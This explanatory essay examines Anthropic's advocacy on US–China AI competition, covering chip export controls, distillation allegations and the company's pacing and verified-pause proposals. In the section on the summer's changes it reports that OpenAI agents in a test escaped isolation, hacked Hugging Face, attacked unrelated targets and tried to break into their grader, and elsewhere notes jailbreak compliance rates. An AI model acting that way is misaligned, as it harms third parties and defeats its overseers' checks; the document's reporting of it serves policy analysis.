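# Anthropic's Call to Outcompete China on AI and Its Support for US–China Safety Cooperation

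## The question and the background it needs

Anthropic is an American AI company that develops the Claude models. It was founded in 2021 by former OpenAI researchers, including Dario Amodei, its chief executive. The company describes its mission as helping humanity come safely through the arrival of very powerful AI, and it lobbies governments to that end. It urges the United States to stay ahead of China in AI and to deny Chinese firms the advanced chips they would need to catch up. It also supports talks with China on catastrophic risks, and since September 2026 it has backed a verified slowdown of AI development that would include China.

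Can a company urge its government to outcompete China and also help bring about a safety agreement with China? Competition makes most governments reluctant to sign agreements with their rivals, but the United States and the Soviet Union still signed arms treaties during the Cold War. Whether the two aims are compatible depends largely on how an American lead would affect negotiations and how Chinese officials interpret American arguments for seeking that lead.

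### The terms

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train these models by processing huge quantities of data on advanced chips, often for months, and need more chips to run the finished models for users. *Compute* means both the chips and the computing done on them. A handful of firms in the United States and allied countries make nearly all of the best chips and the machines that produce them, so compute is the one ingredient of AI that a government can withhold fairly easily, while talent and ideas are much harder to stop at a border.

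*Distillation* lets a developer make do with less compute. The developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model in violation of the competitor's terms of use.

*Recursive self-improvement* is the use of AI to build more capable AI, which then does the same. If this happens fast, a lead of a few months could grow instead of shrinking, so people who expect it to be fast care a great deal about who is ahead when it starts. It would also leave less time to notice problems. The worst of these is *loss of control*, in which AI systems act against human intentions in ways that people cannot stop or correct. Losing control of a system built in either the United States or China would endanger people in both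 countries, which is the main reason to think the two governments have anything to agree about.

The United States and China might agree on *pacing*, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting development, so that safety work can keep up. Neither side is likely to slow down just because the other promises to, so an agreement would probably need *verification*, which means checking that the other party is keeping it.

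### Chip export controls since 2022

In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed broad controls on China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* attributes the controls partly to a belief that the first country to build AI of human-level generality would gain irreversible dominance. The Commerce Department widened the rules a year later. The Trump administration also described AI as a race but was divided over the controls. David Sacks, then its AI adviser, preferred that Chinese AI run on American chips, since cutting off the supply would give China a strong reason to make its own. In 2025 the administration halted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay under the earlier limits, and then licensed them again. The rules still covered only the sale of chips and not their remote use, so a Chinese firm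 could rent American chips in a Malaysian data centre, for example. In mid-November 2026 BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, announced a rule to restrict this remote access. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres now need a licence to use controlled chips to provide "significant" compute to Chinese-headquartered companies. Shipments of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence, with an exception for qualifying American-headquartered buyers. The rule took effect on 19 November.

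### How far behind the Chinese models are

Estimates from the autumn and early winter of 2026 mostly put the best Chinese models between two and seven months behind the best American ones. The range is wide partly because the estimates measure different things.

The newest estimate dates from 3 December. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) covers models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The leading one was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 337 points on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale for comparing models over time. The first publicly available proprietary model to score as high was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which had done so 93 days before the estimate, so the lag was about three months. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. Measured this way, it grows by one day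 every day, even if neither model changes, and drops when the trailing side releases something better. The estimate also leaves out unreleased models, and Raschka acknowledges that the companies may have reached these scores earlier in private.

The gap looks larger over a longer period. Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index, found that Chinese models have trailed the frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that period was American. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. This comparison is between release policies rather than countries, but the leading open-weight model is now Chinese, so the result is reasonably consistent with Raschka's figure of three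 months.

Earlier in 2026, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated a larger gap of about eight months for DeepSeek V4, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested. It used nine benchmarks in five fields, from cybersecurity to mathematics. Two were held-out tests, whose questions model developers had not been able to see. Held-out tests matter because developers can train on the questions of a public benchmark, knowingly or not, which makes their models look closer to the frontier than they are.

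Then in July Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described how the model unsettled policymakers in Washington, who had taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-12-month lead. On Arena, a site that ranks models by people's votes, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. A coding ranking can't establish that the whole lead is gone, as the headline claims. A week after the release, British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which found the model well behind the best American models. The testers gave models 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser and asked for working attacks. The most capable American models managed to run code of their own choosing in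 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. The testers ran only a few benchmarks and called the results preliminary. Still, a model can be level in one skill and well behind in another, and a single number for "the gap" hides that.

Cybersecurity is also where the official American view has shifted most. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, wrote in November that nobody could still assume Chinese models were safely six months behind in this field. It cited an American developer's finding that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (Z.AI) could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release five months earlier. *Open-weight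 AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis by Barry, compared Z.AI's GLM-5.3 with the closed-weight frontier on a set of cyber benchmarks and found a lag of six to seven months, close to the five months in the committee's example. The committee's alarm has more to do with what a model of that strength can do once anyone can download it than with any collapse of the American lead.

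Some estimates are given as percentages and sound much smaller. China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, reported in October in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at about 3 percent, down from 9 percent in May. In the same article, Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University put it at two to three months. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) said the distance between top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely", but warned that benchmarks face growing doubts about their reliability. A small percentage gap and a lag of some months can describe the same two models. On the index that Raschka used, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points and Kimi scored 337, about 8 percent lower, which corresponds to his three-month lag. How much three months matters depends on how fast the frontier is moving, which a percentage doesn't measure.

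### The distillation advisory

In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency offered an explanation for how Chinese firms could stay close to American ones with far less compute. In a joint advisory, they accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies called this the core of how the companies develop AI, and "not merely a supplement".

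The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists the models each company allegedly targeted, including Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, and describes how it allegedly disguised the traffic. The alleged methods included fraudulent accounts, requests passed through resellers that strip out identifying data, and prompts that get a model to write out reasoning its maker keeps hidden. DeepSeek had become famous for training a model for $5.6 million, but the agencies objected that this figure left out the cost of the data it had taken. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that Moonshot drew on 18 American models, including Fable 5.

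The agencies were more careful about the Chinese state's role. They wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying that Beijing ordered them. They also accepted that distillation is a common technique with legitimate uses. A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies answered The Next Web's questions. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and official documents, which describe increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' output. This is better evidence for the general practice than for any one charge of fraud.

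It is harder to say how much of the Chinese firms' progress comes from distillation, but the American companies' countermeasures provide a rough test. In late November The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that Z.AI had missed the planned date for its next flagship model partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to increase from six months to a year or more if the new chip rule cut it off entirely from overseas compute. If those accounts are right, the American lead could widen in 2027, which would make the estimates above out of date.

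### Three claims that need separating

Arguments about Anthropic and China tend to run together three claims, and evidence for one of them often gets used as evidence for another.

One claim is that an American lead is desirable. This judgement about who should hold the most powerful AI systems rests on a forecast of what each government would do with them. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, argued that China's Communist Party would use such systems for automated repression and military advantage. Someone could agree with all of that and have no opinion about diplomacy. It is also possible to share the low opinion of the Party but think pursuing a lead is too dangerous, because a race might push both sides into losing control of their AI systems.

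Another claim is that a lead makes agreement with China more likely. This is a causal claim about bargaining, and it can be false even if a lead is worth having. A government that is far behind may refuse any deal that would keep it there, and a government that is far ahead may lose interest in a deal. Anthropic makes the claim outright in its paper, but about a *large* lead, and it hoped for one of 12 to 24 months. On most of the measures above, the present lead is well under a year. The conditions Anthropic describes have therefore not yet come about, so the outcome of talks in 2026 would neither confirm nor refute its claim.

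The remaining claim is that public hostility to China's government does not harm the chances of an agreement. Hardly anyone defends this explicitly, but anyone who condemns the Communist Party in public while hoping it will sign an agreement is assuming that the hostility does no harm, or little enough to accept. The claim concerns rhetoric, which can vary independently of chip policy. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan opened by declaring a race for "global dominance" while some administration officials wanted to sell China more chips. A government could also keep strict chip controls and say very little about China in public.

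Transformer reports one occasion when the language did seem to matter. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out, and a Chinese participant remarked that its opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's comment about a government document, not about anything Anthropic wrote. But it suggests that such language may do damage mainly by weakening the standing of people inside China who would have to argue for a deal, more than by offending China's leaders.

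## What Anthropic said and did about China up to summer 2026

Most of Anthropic's statements about China have come from Dario Amodei. In October 2024 he published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay mainly about what AI could do for medicine, mental health and poor countries. One passage, about power between states, proposes what he calls an *entente strategy*. A coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, scale up quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries until it had a clear lead in powerful AI.

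*Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, a commentary on the essay, quotes it as saying that the coalition would then use AI to achieve "robust military superiority (the stick)" and offer AI's benefits (the carrot) to a widening group of countries that supported the coalition's strategy to promote democracy. The commentator thought the new idea was to use those benefits to persuade autocracies to stop competing, and then use the same technology to defeat their censorship.

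China could benefit from joining the coalition, but only by accepting terms others had written, including the promotion of democracy, which the Communist Party could hardly welcome. A safety agreement would require much less, since each side would accept limits on its AI systems and keep its own form of government. When Anthropic writes about cooperation with China, it sometimes means China joining the coalition and sometimes means a safety agreement between rivals, and the two are easy to confuse.

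### Export controls after DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower reported cost. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that this made chip controls more important, though some people took it as proof that the controls had failed. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given ability was already falling about fourfold a year, and that DeepSeek was roughly on that trend. When training gets cheaper, he argued, companies spend as much as before, or more, to get a smarter model, so the company with more chips still ends up ahead.

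He expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 chips, worth around $1 billion. He argued that smugglers can hide trade on that scale, but not $100 billion of it. If China got millions of chips anyway, he thought, the result would be a "bipolar" world in which China might put more of its talent into military uses and pull ahead. If it didn't, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a time, and they might make their lead last by using AI to build better AI.

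By late 2026 neither scenario had fully come about, since Chinese companies were short of chips but still close behind. In the essay, Amodei took no position on distillation, which American officials later gave as a main reason Chinese companies were so close.

The essay doesn't propose talks with China, and its conciliatory passages are short. Amodei writes that he doesn't see DeepSeek as an adversary and that the problem is the government it answers to. He adds in a footnote that the aim is to prevent China's military dominance, and that everyone, including China, should benefit from AI in science and medicine.

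Amodei said more about cooperation when asked. Within days he gave an interview to *ChinaTalk*, a podcast on China and technology (Schneider, 2025). Schneider asked how someone who had warned about AI races came to support export controls. Amodei replied that in a neck-and-neck race neither country would have a reason to hold back. He also accepted a common argument against American safety laws, that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down. With a two-year lead, he argued, the United States could spend six months making its own systems safe and still be ahead. It could get that lead by moving faster or by holding China back, but moving faster would leave less time for care. He thought a lead of more than two years wasn't feasible, and he conceded that the whole approach might prove futile.

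Under this plan, the lead gives the United States time for safety work even if China never signs an agreement, so it is at least as much a substitute for an agreement as a way to reach one. Later in the interview, however, Amodei said that the world would eventually need some form of international governance for AI and that the United States should negotiate it from a position of strength.

On near-term cooperation, he told ChinaTalk that he was "relatively skeptical" but that "we should try". He had heard that American officials who raised AI safety with China found little interest. He guessed that treaties might make things 10 percent safer, and said that in that case "we should absolutely seize that 10%". He thought anything bigger would require compelling evidence that AI threatened every country, and he told people who wanted a pause that producing this evidence should be their first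 task. He thought any opening was probably in *track-two* dialogue, meaning contacts between researchers rather than official talks. He also said he would be happy to see DeepSeek copy Anthropic's safety methods.

Amodei gave much the same answer in March 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He called export controls the most important policy for American national security in any field. Asked about the dialogue that the Biden administration had opened with China, he said he was "supportive of this dialog, but not especially optimistic". He saw some hope for cooperation on loss of control, because AI systems that acted against human interests could threaten everyone. He thought the two governments might agree on something narrow, as rivals have on nuclear safety, but he didn't expect this to change the competition between them.

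The same evening, Amodei summarised the plan Anthropic had just sent to the White House. It had six main elements: chip controls, government testing of models, protection against industrial espionage, faster use of AI in fields such as health care, more energy for data centres and preparation for economic disruption. So in early 2025 Amodei supported talks with China when an interviewer raised them, but they were not among his company's main requests to the government.

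Anthropic didn't offer Claude in China, but until September 2025 a Chinese company could still buy access through a subsidiary elsewhere, such as in Singapore. That month Anthropic barred any business more than half owned by companies from China or another unsupported country, wherever the business operated. Its stated reasons were that Chinese law can compel companies to share data with the state's intelligence services and that such customers could use Claude to serve the military or train rival models.

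The ban is in some tension with what Amodei had told ChinaTalk seven months earlier. He had suggested renting AI to China for work on cancer drugs or energy, while blocking military requests, and called this a useful form of trade that should happen. The ban made no exception for such uses. One could defend it by arguing that a company can't reliably tell a harmless customer from a front for someone else, and the later distillation allegations give that argument some support. Even so, of all the ways Amodei had suggested for China to share in AI's benefits, renting it AI was the one Anthropic had the most power to carry out itself.

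### Early 2026

In January 2026 the Trump administration was moving to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. Amodei, speaking at the World Economic Forum in Davos, compared the sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’*, 2026).

Six days later Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay on the dangers of AI. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei again argued that democracies should not sell chips, chipmaking tools or data centres to the Chinese Communist Party, and called this perhaps the most important step they could take. He put the Party first on his list of those who might use AI to seize or entrench power, ahead of democratic governments and AI companies,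 which include Anthropic. He said he felt no animus towards China and that its people would probably suffer most.

Other passages go well beyond keeping ahead. Amodei wanted democracies to have AI that would help their intelligence services "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He also raised the possibility, without quite endorsing it, that people can no longer accept autocracy once powerful AI exists. A Chinese official could regard chip controls as ordinary rivalry but would find it much harder to see these passages that way, because they concern whether the Party should go on governing at all.

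He was more pessimistic about cooperation than he had been a year before. He described himself as a sceptic about most international cooperation on AI, with one narrow exception for biological weapons, since "even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks". He also hoped for an international taboo on the worst uses of AI, such as mass surveillance, but this was aimed largely at governments like China's. He called stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if the democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going, and because no deal could be enforced, he didn't see how anyone could persuade them to stop. That left the idea from the ChinaTalk interview that chip controls would delay the autocracies by a few years, which the democracies could use to build AI more carefully.

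In a February interview with the New York Times, Amodei discussed a mutual, verified slowdown. The proposal he had dismissed in January was different, because the democracies would have slowed down and could only have hoped that China would follow. Neither government could yet check what the other was doing, which was an obstacle to both proposals.

### The 2028 paper

On 14 May 2026, while President Trump was visiting Beijing, Anthropic published *2028*, its longest statement on competition with China. The paper, which doesn't mention the visit, describes two ways the world might look in 2028, by which time the company expects AI to be transforming economies and military power. It argues that what American policymakers do in 2026 will largely determine which one comes about.

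In the scenario Anthropic wants, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and the lead is growing. When an American company makes a leap in 2028 as large as Mythos Preview, the model whose hacking ability alarmed governments in April 2026, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Chip smuggling increasingly fails, and Chinese AI companies win little business outside a small group of autocracies. Other countries want to side with the leader, which enlarges the market for American AI and the coalition that sets its rules. The United States also gains leverage to draw China into cooperation on AI governance, trade and strategic competition.

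In the scenario Anthropic fears, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up for the gap by adopting them faster. State programmes promote their use in industry and the armed forces. Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread through poorer countries, running older chips and cheap models that are good enough for most purposes. China can export its own chips because it meets some domestic demand with American ones that are licensed, smuggled or rented abroad. Its military hackers get into more of the world's critical infrastructure.

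In model quality, the feared scenario is close to how things stood in late 2026. The paper put the American lead at "at least several months" in May. The feared scenario mostly requires things to go on as they are, while the other future requires a lead several times larger than the United States has.

Anthropic bases its case that such a lead is attainable on compute. It cites an analysis projecting that Huawei would produce 4 percent as much total processing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, and a study estimating that, with tighter controls, America would have about 11 times the compute of China's AI sector. It also quotes Chinese executives who complain of shortages. Anthropic argues that Chinese models are nonetheless close because their makers smuggle chips, rent them abroad and distil American models. In one case, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro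 and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. The argument is plausible, but the paper includes no calculation showing that those ratios would produce a lead of 12 to 24 months, and a large compute gap had already existed for some time without producing one.

The policy requests follow from this diagnosis:

- *Chips.* Governments should act against smuggling, close off Chinese companies' access to controlled chips in foreign data centres, tighten the rules on chipmaking equipment and give enforcement agencies more money.
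- *Models.* Congress could make clear in law that distillation attacks are illegal, and American AI companies could share information about them with one another and with the government.
- *Exports.* The Trump administration should keep promoting American chips and models abroad, so that Chinese suppliers have fewer places to establish themselves.

By the end of November the US government had acted on the first two, with the new rule on remote access to chips and the intelligence agencies' advisory on distillation. It is hard to tell how much Anthropic's advocacy contributed. The company has a commercial interest in these measures because it competes with cheaper Chinese models, and the agencies say some developers of those models trained them on Claude's output.

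The paper's section on safety dialogue is six sentences long. In the first four, Anthropic says that it supports dialogue with AI experts in China "when possible", that the whole world has an interest in safe AI, that some risks require engagement between the two countries, and that work on shared challenges serves both. In the other two, it says that the American lead offers the best prospects for engagement. The section doesn't specify which risks to discuss first, who should meet, what an agreement might contain or what Washington should do to bring one about. The paper is more detailed on chips, where it covers the servicing of particular kinds of chipmaking machine.

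Some of this imbalance arises because the paper is about competition and is addressed to American policymakers. But it also contains evidence that would have supported a fuller case for dialogue. It reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and that one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American reference models. It adds that more and more researchers in China worry about AI safety. Anthropic uses this evidence to show that a close race would be dangerous. It could equally have used it to argue for exchanging safety methods with those researchers immediately, without waiting for a larger lead.

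Anthropic is reported to have taken part in dialogue with Chinese experts at least once, before any of these documents appeared. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian company Cohere had attended two private meetings with Chinese AI experts in Geneva in 2023, with Tsinghua University among the Chinese institutions involved. Amodei later told ChinaTalk that this kind of track-two contact was the most likely to work. Anthropic also publishes its research on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, and Chinese developers can read it. The 2028 paper doesn't mention the Geneva meetings or any later ones, so readers can't tell from it whether the company's support for dialogue had led to anything since.

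The paper's language is mixed too. Anthropic says it respects the Chinese people and hopes for peaceful relations, and it objects to the word "race" for suggesting a finish line. It then describes a "race for global AI leadership" and ends by backing those who want democracies to be "winning in 2028".

### June 2026

Three weeks later, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, which was quite different in tone. It is mainly about recursive self-improvement, and reports that by May Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code being added to the company's codebase. Favaro and Clark thought AI that designs its own successors could come sooner than most institutions were ready for, and that people might lose control of it. They concluded that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development.

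They said a pause would require several well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in more than one country, to stop under the same terms, with each able to verify that the others had stopped. An agreement would also have to specify what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic expected that it would slow down or pause if the other frontier developers did so and the means of checking existed.

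In January Amodei had treated the lack of enforcement as a reason to give up on slowing down. By June Anthropic was treating verification as a problem to work on, and said its in-house institute would help build the necessary systems. Its assessment of the danger had changed, but nothing suggests that its opinion of the Chinese government had improved. In early 2025 Amodei had said that only compelling evidence could bring two superpowers to hold back. Anthropic was now publishing its own evidence about the speed of AI development, but not yet about any actual loss of control.

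The statement doesn't name China, but three weeks earlier Anthropic had described China as the only country besides the United States with well-resourced labs pursuing frontier AI, so a pause in "multiple countries" would in practice include Chinese companies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* described the proposal as an extremely complex form of arms control. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* noted that no treaty obliged anyone to take part. Anthropic's motives also drew some suspicion. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that the company had reportedly filed to go public only days before.

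Later in June, Amodei returned to the older strategy almost unchanged. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposed a global coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking equipment among its members and deny them to adversaries. He backed two bills then before Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH, as a first step. He wrote that a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines.

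The essay describes cooperation in much more detail than the 2028 paper does, but only among members of the coalition. Members would coordinate their rules on biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, work together against terrorists, harmonise the approval of new drugs and defend one another. Less like-minded countries could join later if they met the coalition's standards, and ideally the whole world would. One standard is to reject AI-powered repression, which Amodei accuses China's government of practising. By that standard, China would have to change how it governs before it could join the coordinated work on loss of control. Yet a year earlier he had told the Council on Foreign Relations that a narrow understanding with China on that risk might be possible. The essay does not call for talks with Beijing.

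By mid-2026, Anthropic had described two ways China might come to cooperate. In Amodei's essay, China joins a coalition after accepting its standards, while a verified pause would need Chinese labs to take part without first accepting them. The pause would also face a practical difficulty that the coalition doesn't. Favaro and Clark observe that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever secretly kept going could inherit the lead. They cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of missiles, as proof that rivals can verify limits on a complex technology, but add that such regimes took decades to build and that there isn't that much time with AI. Anthropic promised to organise conversations on these questions over the following months with policymakers, researchers, civil society and other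 AI companies, but didn't say whether any participants would be Chinese.

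## Anthropic's plan to slow AI development and its China step

In June 2026 Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing down frontier AI development. By September Amodei wanted companies and governments to slow it down, and his three-step plan put coordination with China last.

### What changed over the summer

In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had already asked for something similar in an open letter. According to a summary by the think tank IFP, they called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The Center for American Progress, another think tank, quotes their warning that AI development might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", but points out that they didn't say how pacing would work.

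That same month, a swarm of OpenAI's unreleased AI agents broke out of isolation during a cybersecurity test, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share models and data. OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July, according to 阿波罗新闻网's *他存心置北京于死地* (2026), a Chinese-language report. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave the incident as one of two reasons for slowing down. He wrote that the agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, given themselves up to help the group succeed and tried to break into the program that graded their work. The attacks hurt no one and did little economic damage, but he feared that in six to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anthropic had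 had similar but less severe incidents of its own.

His other reason was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI.

Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei pide que se frene el desarrollo de la IA*, calls the essay a turning point because in January Amodei had dismissed slowing down, arguing that autocracies would keep developing AI. In September he still took that objection seriously, but as a limit on how far democracies could slow down rather than a reason not to try.

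He had also changed his mind about what extra time would be good for. He writes that when people proposed a pause in 2023, researchers could not have learned much about controlling strong models from the weak ones they had, and he compares this to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. He believes that even an extra year or two spent getting AI systems to act as people intend could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

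### Two steps that don't need China

The first step is to place embedded evaluators, outside inspectors with employee-like access, inside each frontier company. Amodei suggests groups like METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The evaluators would check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else. Under the terms listed in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026), evaluators get desks, badges and company laptops, and can publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic may redact findings only for security, legal, commercial or third-party confidentiality reasons, and the evaluators may say publicly when a redaction mattered.

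Amodei compared them to food inspectors in a CBS interview the next day. The interviewer asked whether inspectors could keep up with such fast-changing technology. According to 龙, in *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*, Amodei replied that inspectors could tell companies what speed they *can* keep up with, which might help set a speed limit.

In the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Parekh reports that Amodei wants regulation to cover every American frontier developer, so that none loses out by being careful. He also wants voluntary industry standards, with the government mediating and waiving antitrust law. He prefers a series of checkpoints. A model that can defeat common sandboxes, the sealed environments in which developers test AI, would need certified alignment properties before release. He thinks companies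 could more easily game a limit on inputs such as training compute.

That preference makes sense among companies that already have inspectors inside. It would be harder to extend to China, because outsiders can at least try to count chips but would need close access to a model to certify its alignment.

By the evening of 12 September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with the call to slow down. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, had argued against slowing down two days earlier.

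### The third step

Amodei proposes that the United States and other democracies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible", while keeping in mind how hard it is to check that those governments comply. Governments, not AI companies, would negotiate. Parekh lists four agreements with Beijing that Amodei considers, from most to least likely.

The first measure is a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, which Amodei thinks is feasible. He had made the same exception to his general scepticism in January. The second is testing models before release through a global standards body, which he thinks would be hard to give any real power. The third is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, modelled on the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on nuclear missiles in the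 1970s. He thinks this is just at the edge of what is possible. The last is a full pause, which he considers unlikely any time soon.

A bioweapons ban has the best chance of being agreed, but it would do the least about the dangers that prompted the essay because it is aimed at people who misuse AI. It wouldn't have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and it wouldn't slow AI research that is outrunning human understanding. The speed limit would slow that research, but each government would need to know how much of the other country's AI research is done by AI, which is hard to see from outside. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any pacing commitment. For this to work between rivals, Chinese labs would have to admit inspectors whom Americans trust, and American labs would presumably have to admit inspectors whom China trusts.

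Amodei also sets a limit on how far democracies should slow down before any such agreement. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes him as saying that pacing is "limited by the lead" American companies have over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party. If the companies slow down by more than that lead, he argues, projects associated with the Party will pull ahead.

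*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei's reason for the China step. He agrees with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger for the United States ...". He argues that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing" and, if those risks did not materialize, could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

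Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts this argument more than he demonstrates it. He objects that Amodei doesn't explain how a lead in models becomes military domination, when drones also require minerals, factories and trained units. He adds that Amodei warns about AI escaping human control and then assumes that China's AI would obey China. That isn't quite fair, because Amodei considers both the possibility that Chinese developers lose control of their AI and the possibility that they keep control and use it. But the first possibility does little to support a limit based on the lead, since a Chinese company three months behind could also lose control of a system, and so could an American one. Shultz disputes that American companies are carefully preventing such a loss of control, and the Hugging Face incident, which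 began at OpenAI, supports his view.

To keep the lead as large as possible, Amodei asks for much the same restrictions as Anthropic did in May. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) quotes his request that Washington "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". He also wants a crackdown on chip smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote access to data centres abroad, action against unauthorised distillation, and better security at AI companies to prevent model theft. Parekh says Amodei gives a window of three to five years for this. China's commerce ministry responded within two days, calling the essay further proof of an American pursuit of "technological hegemony".

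Anthropic supported these restrictions before the new plan, but they also have a role in it. If American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead, anything that holds China back gives them more time, as Amodei had already argued on ChinaTalk. In late 2026 most estimates put the lead at two to seven months, and Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. Democracies that followed his rule couldn't get that much time unless their lead grew several times over or China slowed down too.

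Chip controls might enlarge the US lead without China's consent, but an agreement requires that consent. Amodei recommends coordinated pacing partly on the grounds that it wouldn't sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI". That may reassure an American politician, but to a Chinese negotiator it would sound like an offer to stay behind at a fixed distance. Salib and Simon Goldstein's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) argues that China will never accept a deal that puts it permanently in second place, and that the United States should seek a mutual deal by threatening to throttle China's AI. For the threat to work, China must be able to avoid the throttling by agreeing to the deal.

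### Part 2

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) turned to American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He restated the third step in half a sentence, saying the United States should pursue coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". In a footnote, he applauded the White House for agreeing to an incident-reporting hotline with China at the September summit and for encouraging further cooperation.

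The new wording replaces "authoritarian governments" with China and omits "to the extent this is possible". Perhaps Amodei was only being brief. He was clearer on chips. Holding the line means keeping the controls in place while the two governments talk, so he doesn't sound willing to trade them for an agreement, as Salib and Goldstein's approach would seem to require.

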